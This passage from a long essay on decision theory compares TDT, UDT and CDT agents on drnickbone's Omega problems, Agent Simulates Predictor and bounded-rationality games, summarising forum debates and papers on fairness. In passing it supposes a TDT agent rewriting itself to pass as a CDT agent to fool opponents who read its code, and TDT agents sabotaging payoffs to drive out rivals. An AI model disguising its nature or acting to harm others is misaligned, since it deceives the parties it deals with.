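The other problem has ten numbered boxes. One holds $1,000,000, the rest are empty, and the player may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times and put the prize in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If there was a tie, Omega used the box with the lowest number.

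The TDT agent's ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest of them is at most 1/10. The prize is always in a box with that smallest probability, so the agent can't win more than 10% of the time. Its best strategy is to take each box with probability 1/10. All ten boxes then tie, and the prize goes in box 1. An agent of another kind can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. The TDT agent averages $100,000, and the other agent gets $1,000,000. With 1,000 boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning would fall to 0.1%.

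Randomising works better against an ordinary diagonal opponent. If Omega hid the prize at random among the tied boxes, every player would win 10% of the time. The TDT agent falls behind because other players can use the tie-breaking rule to work out where the prize is.

The rule works only if Omega can recognise a tie. One commenter proposed that Omega should have to estimate the probabilities by counting choices. Even after a billion runs, chance would decide which box the simulated agent had taken least often, so no outsider could predict it and everyone would be back to a 10% chance of finding the money. drnickbone replied that Omega could examine how the agent's program uses random bits and prove that the probabilities are equal, though there might be no easy proof if the program can keep asking for more bits. Otherwise, Omega could treat the boxes as tied unless the totals differed significantly,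 which would restore nearly all of the rival's advantage. A TDT agent could then take box 1 about 10.001% of the time without this showing clearly in a billion runs, but it would raise its average winnings by only about $10.

### Why the problems seem fair

Both problems appear to be decision-determined, meaning that the payoffs depend only on what the agent chooses. In Problem 1, Omega finished its simulation before the player arrived, and it doesn't examine the player. With the opaque box full, anyone who takes only that box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. A TDT agent that took both by accident would also get $1,001,000.

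Yet in the bottom row of the table, taking both boxes earns a TDT agent $1,000 and a CDT agent $1,001,000. The $1,000 is what a TDT agent would get if TDT recommended taking both, since the simulated agent would then have taken both too. So whether the problem is fair depends on whether the simulated agent's choice stays fixed when we ask what the player would have earned by choosing differently. If it stays fixed, the payoff depends only on the act. If it changes with the player's choice, as the logical theories hold, the same act earns different agents different amounts. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify which comparison to make, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem was about much the same question.

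One commenter said that the agents have different information. Every agent except the TDT agent knows that it isn't the one in the simulation. The TDT agent lacks this knowledge because of the theory it runs, not because of anything it decides. Omega's announcement makes this difference easy to miss. If Omega never lies, it can tell the simulated agent about an earlier simulation only if there was one, and that simulation would need another before it, and so on. Another commenter suggested a truthful version, in which Omega tells each agent that it is either the simulated agent or one that came after it. A CDT agent can then tell that it came after the simulation, but a TDT agent can't tell which of the two it is.

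### Has Omega named a theory in disguise?

One reply to drnickbone compared Problem 1 to the Omega who pays people for choosing alphabetically. On this view, Omega has set up the problem so that everyone except a TDT agent can get both sums of money, and the simulation merely hides that the problem singles out TDT.

This answer explains the original problem fairly well, but drnickbone's follow-up, *Sneaky strategies for TDT*, contains versions that don't mention TDT. Omega picks an agent at random from a mixed population, simulates it, and fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes one box. In the simplest case, suggested by a commenter, Omega is equally likely to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The simulated TDT agent takes one box and the simulated CDT agent takes both, so the opaque box is full half the time. A TDT agent playing the game therefore averages $500,000, while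 a CDT agent averages $501,000 because it also takes the second box. Omega was equally likely to simulate either kind of agent, so it is hard to say that it singled one out.

A TDT agent can't catch up by taking both boxes, because the simulated TDT agent would do so too and the opaque box would always be empty. If the agent's choice settles what its simulated counterpart did, its average winnings are:

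| | The other theory recommends one box | The other theory recommends both |
|---|---|---|
| Its own theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Its own theory recommends both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, a theory's agents make $499,000 more if it recommends one box. CDT agents finish $1,000 ahead of TDT agents, but they would have made $499,000 more if CDT had recommended one box. A defender of CDT will reject the table because it treats a finished simulation as depending on the player's choice. But for anyone who accepts the table, it explains why a theory might do as well as possible here and still not come first.

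The result doesn't require many TDT agents. If a proportion p of the population follows TDT, taking one box adds p × $1,000,000 to a TDT agent's expected winnings and costs it $1,000, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.1%. If p is 1% and everyone else takes both boxes, TDT agents average $10,000 and CDT agents $11,000.

TDT agents could make sure that nobody beats them in Problem 1 by all taking both boxes. The opaque box would then be empty for everyone, and all players would get $1,000. drnickbone considered this as a long-term strategy for driving out rival theories, but thought it sounded like a rather unfriendly form of AI. A TDT agent that only wants money shouldn't do it, because it would lose $999,000 to stop a rival from getting $1,000 more than it does. A commenter thought that having this option was enough to undermine Problem 1 as a criticism, since an agent whose goal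 was to avoid being outperformed could achieve it.

### Can Omega set the same trap for every theory?

Another reply is that any theory can be made to lose in this way. If Omega simulates a follower of some theory X in Problem 2, X's followers win at most 10% of the time, while a follower of another theory can find the prize if they have enough computing power. A later version needs only two acts and two prizes. Omega works out what a follower of X would do in this problem, then pays $100 to anyone who does the same and $200 to anyone who chooses the other act. If X picks an act without randomising, its followers always get $100, while someone who tosses a coin averages $150.

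A participant in the forum discussion compared this to Gödel's theorem. A designer could add a special instruction to TDT that gives the right answer to the problem built against it, but Omega can then build a new problem against the amended theory. In the same way, adding an unprovable sentence to the axioms of arithmetic leaves other sentences unprovable. The participant noted that Omega can't build such a problem if the agent can compute things that Omega can't, for example by using an oracle that tells it whether any given program will ever stop.

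This is a good answer to anyone who takes Problem 2 as evidence that CDT is better than TDT, but it works less well for Problem 1. If Omega simulates a CDT agent in Problem 1, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty. A CDT player then gets $1,000, and nobody gets more. Only theories that recommend taking one box can fall behind in this way, so a defender of CDT may say that Problem 1 shows a real disadvantage of one-boxing.

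Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona with Carl in a game built around a copy of Carl. In drnickbone's problems, this means that each agent should play the version in which Omega simulates the agent's own theory. In Problem 1, the TDT agent then gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000. In Problem 2, neither can win more than 10% of the time, and a commenter doubted that a CDT agent would ever reach a decision, because it would keep trying to work out what its simulated counterpart did. This seems a reasonable way to compare the theories, but it turns Problem 1 back into Newcomb's problem, so it will persuade only people who already judge theories by their winnings in Newcomb's problem.

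### Could a near-copy escape?

Suppose two TDT agents, Alice and Bob, run programs that differ only in a comment giving the agent's name, which has no effect on how the program runs. Omega reveals that in Problem 1 it simulated Alice's program. Alice has to take one box, because the simulated agent is exactly like her and will do whatever she does. Bob can see that the program isn't his. He concludes that the simulated agent took one box, because it was looking at its own code and so was in the same position as Alice. He takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

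One participant objected that Bob was inconsistent, because TDT agents are supposed to cooperate with their copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet Bob treats Alice as a copy there and as a stranger in Problem 1. The reply was that the Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetrical, because each player sees a program that differs from its own only in the comment. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice sees her own code exactly, but Bob doesn't see his. Alice and Bob can both follow the same rule of taking one box unless they can prove that they are not the simulated agent.

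A difference in code doesn't always free an agent from having to choose as the simulated agent does. Another participant imagined an agent that converts every sum into yen before applying TDT, and thought this agent could prove that its choice must match the simulated agent's. The same participant doubted that an agent that follows TDT unless a walrus is nearby would be free in a room without walruses. Bob's comment is a smaller difference than either of these, but it frees him because his rule is to compare the two programs and act on what he finds.

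*Sneaky strategies for TDT* describes the limits of this escape. Alice still does worse than a CDT agent on the problem built from her own code. Agents that distinguish themselves so readily might also fail to cooperate when they should, and drnickbone wanted a formal analysis before ruling that out. Most importantly, Omega need not reveal the code. If it reveals only that it picked a TDT agent at random, no TDT agent can prove that it wasn't the one picked. They all take one box, and CDT agents again do better.

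In Problem 2, TDT agents can use the differences between their programs to hide the prize. Each agent scrambles its source code into a number and uses the first bit to decide whether it always takes box 1 or box 2. If the simulated agent always takes box 1, the prize goes in box 2, the lowest-numbered box it never takes. If it always takes box 2, the prize goes in box 1. A TDT player that doesn't know which box the simulated agent takes wins half the time, and so does a CDT player.

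Omega can defeat this too, by simulating many different TDT agents and finding the box they take least often as a group. If they all take their favourites, the prize goes in box 3, which no TDT agent takes. So they do best to choose evenly among all ten boxes, and their chance is 10% again. By varying what Omega reveals and what the simulated agent sees, drnickbone and a commenter found versions in which a TDT agent could win about 50%, 91% or almost 100% of the time. The size of TDT's disadvantage therefore depends heavily on details that have little to do with how well anyone reasons.

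### Would a ban on simulating one theory help?

The simplest fix would be to let Omega simulate whoever is playing, but not a fixed decision theory. Under this rule, Newcomb's problem would still be fair, but drnickbone's original problems would not be.

The commenter who proposed this noted that Omega might run a calculation equivalent to TDT without naming TDT or knowing that the two were equivalent. A referee can't always check, because no general procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same answers. drnickbone's last version of Problem 2 is even harder to exclude. Omega predicts which agents will exist in the future, simulates a random sample of them and puts the prize in the box they are least likely to take. If most future agents follow TDT, the result is the same as before, although the rules don't mention any theory.

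A stricter ban on any situation that contains a copy of the agent's reasoning would go much too far. One participant imagined a stock-trading program with thousands of near-identical copies already in the market. Each copy does worse if it ignores the others, and it is fair to expect it to take them into account. The ban would also exclude the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, which defenders of the logical theories regard as one of the best cases for those theories.

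Someone else proposed calling a problem fair if an agent that chose by tossing a predictable coin would get exactly what it would get by reasoning to the same choice. Newcomb's problem passes this test if Omega can foresee the coin toss. Problem 1 fails, because a TDT agent that took both boxes because of the coin would get $1,001,000, while one that reasoned its way to taking both would get $1,000. The proposer soon noticed that the test also excludes ordinary interactions, such as some Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which another player responds to whether the agent is trying to predict it.

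The participant who made the comparison with Gödel doubted that any repair of this kind would work. Excluding every problem like drnickbone's would be like proving that arithmetic is complete except for sentences like Gödel's, and nobody in the discussion had an exact definition of "like".

### What if the rival can't run the simulation?

A CDT agent needs hardly any computing power to win Problem 1, because it takes both boxes without asking what the simulated agent did. An EDT agent needs more. If it can't work out what the simulated agent chose, it may treat its own choice as evidence of that, since both agents are reasoning about the same boxes. It will then take one box if doing so raises its probability that the opaque box is full by more than 0.1 percentage points, and get the same $1,000,000 as the TDT agent.

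In Problem 2, a rival has to find the prize, which it can do by running the simulation if it has enough computing power. The calculation isn't circular, because the simulated agent isn't trying to predict the rival. If the simulated agent is equally likely to choose each box, the rival can use the short argument for box 1 instead of running the simulation.

drnickbone suggested a way for TDT agents to block the short argument. They could take one of the boxes very slightly less often than the others, and pick that box by a long calculation that only they and Omega can complete. Suppose they take it with probability 9.9991% and each of the others with probability 10.0001%, and the calculation is equally likely to end on any box. A rival that can't complete it can only guess.

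| Player | Chance of winning | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | 9.9991% | $99,991 |
| Rival that can't complete the calculation | 10% | $100,000 |
| Rival that can complete it | 100% | $1,000,000 |

The slower rival's lead shrinks from $900,000 to $9. This defence, like the private coin in the rock-paper-scissors tournament, works only until someone uses a faster computer.

One critic argued that computing power explains this whole family of problems. On this view, a rival has to think for longer than a theory's followers do to beat the theory on the problem built against it, and it is no surprise that an agent with eleven years to think can beat one with ten. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a theorem that supports this view. The theorem concerns a version of UDT that chooses by searching for proofs of what each act would lead to. On any problem where the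 payoff provably depends only on the act, this agent does at least as well as a given rival if the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival chooses and gets.

The theorem fixes the problem first and then allows the agent whatever axioms it needs. An agent with stronger axioms is no longer the agent that Omega simulated, and Omega can build a new problem against it. As with Lewis and Richardson's choosers and predictors, each problem can have an agent strong enough for it even if no single agent is strong enough for all of them.

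A lack of computing power isn't why the TDT agent loses in the original Problem 2 either. It can follow the short argument as easily as anyone else, so it knows that the prize is in box 1. But if it were more likely to take box 1, the simulated agent would have been too, and Omega would have put the prize in another box. A faster computer would help only by making the player different from the agent that Omega simulated, and if Omega reveals the code it used, changing a comment can do that without any extra computing power.

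## Can the agent with more computing power be the one that loses?

More computing power can help an agent win the guessing game or find the prize in drnickbone's ten boxes. In the 2009 discussion that led to the rock-paper-scissors tournament, Yudkowsky claimed that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. The same goes for knowledge, since an agent that knows more can still follow the strategy it would have followed in ignorance. He took regret about either as a sure sign that something was wrong with how the agent decides. Wei Dai answered with a game in which one player's extra computing power costs both players money.

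### A simulation that prevents cooperation

Two agents that reason similarly but aren't exact copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Seeing the move normally ends any correlation between the two choices, because the move is now a known fact, and the second player does better by defecting. A UDT agent avoids this by choosing its policy as if it had not seen anything yet. It still treats the other player's move as linked to its own policy, so the two can cooperate.

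Dai then supposed that the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first one completely:

1. The second player runs the simulation and learns the first player's move with certainty.
2. It now regards that move as fixed, whatever it does itself.
3. Defecting pays more against a fixed move, so it defects.
4. The first player can't run the second player's program, but it can follow this argument. It expects the second player to defect, so it defects too.

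With the payoffs from the 2003 challenge, each player gets $1 instead of the $2 they could have had if the second player's computer had been slower.

Another participant asked why the second player would do something that provokes mutual defection. Dai replied that it has no choice. In his formulation of UDT, one part of the program works out the logical consequences of each possible choice, and the rest of the program uses the answers. If that part runs a full simulation whenever it can, nothing else in the program stops it. The machine could use less computing power, as Yudkowsky said, but the theory running on it doesn't include that as an option. Forbidding simulation altogether wouldn't help, because simulating the opponent is the right thing to do in rock-paper-scissors.

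### Moving first without moving earlier

Yudkowsky described such games in terms of who moves "logically first", which need not be the player who moves earlier in time. His example was Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve or crash. A driver whose opponent is a perfect predictor doesn't need to act early. If she is certain to drive straight, the predictor knows this and faces the same choice. The predictor moves logically second because its choice depends on hers.

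Yudkowsky thought that moving logically second always seemed to be a disadvantage, and he asked for counterexamples. Participants gave him three: a general who knows the enemy's plan has the upper hand; a buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the market price may each want the other to name a figure first; and in rock-paper-scissors, the player who knows the other's move wins. Whether foresight helps therefore depends on the game.

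Dai suggested that a player might get to move logically first by having little computing power, as long as the opponent knows it. Yudkowsky called computing power a red herring. He said that TDT needs very little of it in simple games, and he found it odd to imagine agents competing to be stupider. He also denied that a predictor has to give in to whatever it foresees. Giving in to threats encourages people to make them, he argued, so an agent should respond only to offers that it wants people to make. Such an agent would accept a profitable exchange of silver for gold but refuse a ransom demand, even if the other side had already resolved to ignore the refusal.

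Yudkowsky concluded that neither player would manage to move logically first, since both would like to. He had no theory of what would happen instead, and he acknowledged that this gap was the real issue in his dispute with Dai.

### Stupid winners

Dai also asked why TDT seemed to produce "stupid winners", players who do better because they reason less. Yudkowsky compared a player that always defects to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they discussed, two cooperators get $5 each and two defectors get $1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets $6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose 1% of the players in a large population always defect, the rest run TDT, and nobody can tell whom they are playing.

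| | Average winnings of a TDT agent | Average winnings of the cardboard |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agents cooperate | $4.95 | $5.95 |
| TDT agents defect | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The cardboard finishes a dollar ahead, but the TDT agents would lose $3.95 each if they copied it. With these payoffs, they do better to keep cooperating until cardboard makes up 80% of the population.

Yudkowsky said that the cardboard's winnings don't make it smarter than the TDT agents. But he was wary of this argument because a card that reads "take only one box" earns more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, and he does count that against CDT. He thought the two cases differ in who writes the card and why. A card that nobody wrote does move logically first, but it can't adapt to any other situation. Someone who writes "D" because TDT agents will cooperate with the card is responding to those agents, so it is doubtful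 that the writer has moved first.

Dai replied that a TDT agent might want to rewrite itself as a CDT agent before the game, so that opponents who read its code could not treat it differently from a real one. Yudkowsky thought any good reason to do this would also be a good reason simply to defect. Another participant pointed out that opponents might suspect the trick. If many agents disguised themselves this way, opponents would stop trusting that any CDT agent was real, and the disguise would no longer work.

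### Agent Simulates Predictor

In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher reduced these cases to a single-player problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, or ASP. It has the same two boxes and payoffs as Newcomb's problem, but the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent and relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent runs UDT and can fully simulate the predictor.

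The agent runs the simulation and finds out whether the opaque box is full. It then gives the answer a probability of 1, whichever act it considers. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so the agent takes both. The predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and has a computer fast enough to run the simulation, so it can deduce this without simulating anything. It leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that the predictor could expect to take only the opaque box would have received $1,000,000.

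The problem is consistent, though some readers thought it contradicted itself because the predictor responds to the agent's choice while the agent treats the prediction as independent of that choice. The predictor correctly foresees that the agent will take both boxes, and the agent correctly computes that the opaque box is empty. The agent's mistake, if it is one, is to conclude that the opaque box would have been empty even if the agent had been disposed to take only one box.

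Another reader asked why UDT doesn't handle this the way it handles other cases where the agent knows too much. Parfit's stranded man is already home when he has to decide whether to pay, and a UDT agent in his place pays anyway, because agents with a policy of paying get rescued. By the same logic, a UDT agent should take one box even when it knows the box is empty. Vladimir Slepnev, who worked on formal versions of UDT, replied that agents using the existing versions couldn't find the argument for doing so. They can ignore their observations when they choose a policy, but not what they have proved. Such an agent also doesn't know that it will use only a small part of its computing budget, so it can't prove that taking one box would lead the predictor to expect one-boxing.

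Another participant argued that AIXI would lose even the ordinary Newcomb's problem for much the same reason. With unlimited computing power, it can work out whether the opaque box is full, and then it takes both boxes. Omega can easily predict this and leave the opaque box empty.

### Two searches for a proof

In 2011, Slepnev formalized ASP as a problem about two programs. The predictor searches all proofs up to a certain length for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. The agent searches proofs up to a far greater length for statements of the form "if I do this, I get that much", and takes the action with the highest payoff it finds. This limit is high enough for the agent to prove what the predictor did by writing out every step of the predictor's calculation.

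| What the predictor did | What the agent proves about one box | What the agent proves about both | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both |
| Left it empty | $0 | $1,000 | Both |

The predictor can prove that the agent takes both boxes in either row, even though it has far too little room to write out the agent's calculation. The proof is short because it doesn't depend on which row is real. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the second row becomes the real one. Slepnev's predictor would also leave the box empty if it found no proof either way.

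The short proof has to assume that the agent's proof system is consistent. Otherwise the predictor couldn't rule out the agent proving something false, such as that one box pays a fortune. So the predictor has an axiom that the agent's system is consistent, but the agent has no such axiom about the predictor. A commenter called this an unfair advantage in knowledge. Giving the agent a matching axiom wouldn't work, because each system could then prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent.

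A later pair of examples separates the effect of stronger axioms from the effect of more computing power. The examples use Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. ZFC is stronger, and it can prove that PA never proves anything false.

| Agent's search | Omega's search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs, without limit | Agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |
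| All PA proofs, without limit | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent has a short proof that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. From this, the agent can infer that Omega will fill the box if the agent takes only one, even though it couldn't run Omega's whole search. It looks for proofs of the highest payoffs first. It finds no proof that either act yields $1,001,000, then finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box. In the second row, Omega can reason about the agent in this way, while the agent can learn about Omega only by tracing its calculation. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* reworks both examples with idealised oracles, which can determine whether a program will ever stop, and gets the same results.

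These examples suggest that speed alone doesn't cause the loss in ASP. The losing agent can calculate the prediction, but it doesn't trust the predictor's reasoning, so it can't see that the prediction depends on its choice. A commenter on the examples pointed out that one could argue such an agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it troubling that the agent can prove that taking one box would pay nothing but can't prove that it would pay a million.

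### Nine dollars to one

Dai described a game whose result reflects even worse on the stronger player. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly.

The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it predicts people very well. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because anything higher would get it nothing. So he writes 9 and receives $9, and the agent receives $1. Writing 10 would be risky, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so would have no reason to write 0. Two UDT agents would presumably have settled on $5 each.

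The agent gets $1 because the human can count on it to choose its best response to whatever he demands. Its loss can't be explained by the human's computing power, since he does hardly any computing, or by a lack of information, since the agent knew his number before it wrote its own.

Suppose the agent instead adopts Yudkowsky's attitude to threats, and writes 5 whenever the human writes more than 5. If the human writes 5 or less, the agent takes what is left. A human who understands this policy writes 5, and each player gets $5, but a human who has heard only that the agent is a good predictor still writes 9, and both get nothing. If a fraction r of humans would lower their demands to 5, the firm policy earns the agent an average of 5r dollars, which is more than it would get by accepting $1 from everyone when r is above 1/5.

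The agent's best policy depends on how well humans understand it. The human who writes 9 knows more about UDT than he seems to, because his one belief about it, that the agent won't refuse, has to be true. If the agent would refuse, his misunderstanding leaves him with nothing.

### The tyranny of the weak

Economists had found a similar effect twenty years earlier. In *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied a game repeated forever by two players, one with unlimited reasoning power and one that can use only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton's current state determines its move, and the other player's move then determines its next state. Its states must also be connected, meaning that the other player can move it from any state to any other.

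The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best against every automaton whose states are connected. Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that the states must be connected because an automaton could otherwise be "vengeful" and punish the unlimited player forever for one early move. When the states are connected, the unlimited player can experiment until it learns how the automaton behaves. The experiments don't reduce its final score, because that score is its average payoff over infinitely many rounds.

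Gilboa and Samet showed that the weaker player can sometimes exploit the stronger player's dominant strategy as a kind of blackmail. The weaker player knows that the stronger one will find the best reply to any automaton, so it can pick an automaton for which that reply benefits the weaker player.

A small automaton is enough to do this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With Fortnow and Whang's payoffs, in dollars, two cooperators get $3 each and two defectors get $1 each, while a lone defector gets $4 and leaves the other player nothing. Suppose the weaker player uses an automaton that alternates between cooperating and defecting, as long as the stronger player cooperates every time. If the stronger player ever defects, the automaton defects until the stronger player has cooperated twice in a row, and then starts again by cooperating. It needs only four states. The stronger player's main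 options are:

| Stronger player's behaviour | Its average per round |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $1.50 |
| Defect whenever the automaton cooperates, then cooperate twice to end the punishment | $1.33 |
| Always defect | $1.00 |

The stronger player does best by always cooperating, so it gets $1.50 a round while the automaton gets $3.50. If they had both cooperated throughout, each would have received $3.

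This works only because the players' interests partly coincide. Gilboa and Samet also proved that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the stronger player can push the automaton's long-run average down to the most the automaton can guarantee itself. For example, a deterministic automaton that plays the guessing game eventually loses every round. Fortnow and Whang attribute the difference to whether the automaton's move affects the most the stronger player can earn in a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that maximum is $4 if the automaton cooperates and $1 if it defects, so the automaton can reward or punish the stronger player. In the guessing game, the maximum is $1 whatever the automaton does.

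Fortnow and Whang also show that a stronger player can forgo large earnings while learning how a weak opponent plays. They describe an automaton that works like a combination lock, defecting until the other player has entered a secret sequence of moves. An automaton with 21 states has a 20-move sequence, and for any strategy the stronger player might use, there is some sequence it won't try in the first million or so rounds. In each of those rounds it earns at most $1, when it could have earned $4. If the weaker player may use any polynomial-time program, there is one against which no computable strategy comes within a dollar a round of what the best reply earns.

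The weaker player's advantage comes from commitment, not from its limited ability. Once it has picked an automaton, it can't change its mind, even when following the automaton means carrying out a punishment that hurts both sides. *Incentive constraints in games with bounded memory* (Monte, 2014) removes this commitment. Its weaker player can't remember everything, but at every point it does what is best given its beliefs. In the repeated coordination game the paper analyses, the tyranny of the weak disappears.

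The human in Dai's game likewise gains nothing from being slow if the agent can still persuade him not to write 9. He wins because the agent sees that he will write it regardless. Limited computing power can help make this credible, since a player that can't work out the other side's response can't react to it.

### Deciding before the answer comes in

The obvious repair for ASP is to make the agent decide before it has worked out the prediction. One participant in the forum discussions suggested that the agent use only a small fraction of its budget, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what it will do. Slepnev liked the idea but pointed out that his version of UDT included no concept of stopping. It could prove that every long proof leads to only $1,000 and still go on to find a long proof and act on it.

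Another idea was to have the agent make the prediction hard to deduce quickly, while keeping it easy to deduce what the predictor would do if the agent took one box. The agent would then act on this conditional statement without learning the prediction. Critics objected that an agent that searches every proof up to a great length will find the one that traces the predictor's calculation. The idea therefore works only if the agent stops searching early, which brings back the original difficulty.

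Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* splits the agent's reasoning into two stages. The agent first thinks briefly and picks a policy for how to act on whatever it learns later. It then uses the rest of its computing power to carry out the policy. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists the post among the main ones on the subject.

Suppose the predictor can follow 10,000 steps of the agent's reasoning, and the agent would need a million steps to simulate the predictor. If the agent picks its policy after 1,000 steps, it doesn't yet know the prediction and can still see that the prediction depends on its policy. It chooses to take one box whatever it learns later. The predictor can follow those 1,000 steps, so it fills the box. The agent can still use its extra computing power on problems where more calculation helps, such as rock-paper-scissors against a weaker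 program.

It is hard for the agent to choose when to commit. After ten steps it may not understand the game well enough to pick a sensible policy, but after a million it already knows the prediction. The right time depends on how fast the other party is, which the agent may not know. Committing early can also leave both sides with nothing if both do it, as when two players in the demand game each commit to demanding 9 before thinking about the other.

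*Asymptotic Decision Theory*, another proposal on the same list, judges an agent by its long-run performance on an endless sequence of similar problems. In the ASP version, the agent and the predictor play a long series of rounds, and both know what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor forecasts by logical induction, so it can learn from the agent's past choices as well as by reasoning about the agent's program. An agent that keeps taking one box will eventually find it full nearly every time, however much the agent computes before each choice.

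### Is two-boxing an error or a preference?

In a long series, taking one box starts to look like an investment, because the agent gives up $1,000 now so that the predictor will expect it to one-box later. Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who both work on the mathematical theory of agents, disagreed about how to judge an agent that doesn't think the investment is worthwhile.

Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last 1,000 rounds in which the agent took one box. Taking one box once more raises that probability by 0.1 percentage points in each of the next 1,000 rounds, which is worth $1,000 a round. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at d dollars now, and one in the round after that at d², it should take one box when

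d + d² + d³ + … + d¹⁰⁰⁰ > 1

This holds when d is above about one half. A patient agent takes one box every time, but an agent that values the next round less than half as much as the current round takes both boxes every time.

Kosoy held that the impatient agent is right to take both boxes. It prefers a small gain now to a large one later, and any plan that includes taking one box would give it less of what it wants. If it could commit itself in a way the predictor could see before the first round, it would do so and be better off. Demski said this made the agent's discounting look wrong in the way that people criticise hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but changes her mind when the 30 days are up. He also thought there was a problem unrelated to discounting, because the two-boxer can imagine having been a one-boxer and regret that it wasn't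 one.

To remove the effect of patience, Demski let both parties think for a while before the first round. The predictor can read the agent's program and has learned from similar cases, so its first prediction is likely to be right. A one-boxer would then find a full box in round one, which even the most impatient agent would prefer. Demski also considered an agent that knows this is the last problem of its kind it will face. It has no future predictions to protect, so it takes both boxes, and even a slow predictor can predict this. If everyone knows which round will be the last, the same reasoning can lead the agent to take both boxes in many of the earlier rounds too.

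Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be reliable in the first round if the agent was much more powerful, because the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite, as Scriven's chooser did. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to, and that the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and it would also learn that one-boxing leads to full boxes.

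Demski accepted that an impatient agent should take both boxes if the predictor's first guess doesn't depend on the agent at all. But he pointed out that deliberation takes time, and that a slow predictor may be able to follow the early part of it. An agent could spend some of its thinking time practising on smaller games chosen at random. It might notice that deciding early works better in some of them, and then decide early in the game it actually faces.

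Kosoy thought this reasonable and sketched how an agent in her own framework could learn it. The agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor that simulates it at the start of each round. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computing power for the predictor to simulate, in which case the predictor may defect. The agent can learn that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and avoids such programs. It could also learn exactly how the predictor's move depends on the agent's internal state, but this would guarantee it only the payoff for mutual defection. The simple rule guarantees more, so the agent comes to follow it.

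By this point they agreed on more than at the start. Both proposals now treat how much to compute as one of the agent's choices, with its own consequences, as Soares's game with the thermometer did. They still disagreed about an agent that has had no chance to learn any of this. Kosoy's view seems right if the predictor's guess is already fixed. But if the predictor can follow how the agent decides, even an impatient agent would get more by being a one-boxer, so its impatience can't justify taking both boxes.

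### Is ASP a fair problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. A participant in a later forum thread agreed but doubted that this defence covers ASP, where the predictor can follow some algorithms and not others. A predictor that searches only short proofs fills the box for an agent that immediately takes one box. If the agent instead simulates the predictor and then works through a long calculation that happens to end in "one box", the predictor may find no proof of this and leave the box empty. As with the quick and slow one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, the same act earns different amounts, so the problem isn't decision-determined.

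Slepnev agreed that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit and noted that it fits none of the three formal classes of fair problems he had defined. Another participant argued that the world should respond only to an agent's strategy, which states what the agent will do in response to each thing it might observe. A decision theory produces this strategy from a description of the world and a set of preferences. On this view, a predictor that examines the theory behind the strategy breaks the rules, so ASP is badly posed.

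Dai took the opposite side. He considers a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he said ASP was meant to capture part of what happens when people bargain. Negotiators form general impressions of one another without being able to simulate each other's thoughts. Another participant considered a problem unfair if its predictor could never exist, such as an Omega that never makes a mistake. ASP does well by that standard, since its predictor is slower than the agent and needs only a general idea of how the agent thinks. ASP also differs from the game that pays people for choosing alphabetically, because an agent that only wants money can win at ASP if it manages to decide early.

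The most precise argument for fairness relies on the long series of rounds. A predictor that learns from the agent's record will eventually treat the quick one-boxer and the slow one alike, because their records are the same. In the long run, an agent's payoff therefore depends only on its policy, and an agent that keeps taking both boxes gets $1,000 a round because of that policy.

I think the single-round version is unfair to some agents, such as the slow one-boxer, because the predictor misjudges them. I think it is fair to the UDT agent it was designed to catch, because the predictor correctly expected that agent to take both boxes.

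## Can fairness be defined exactly?

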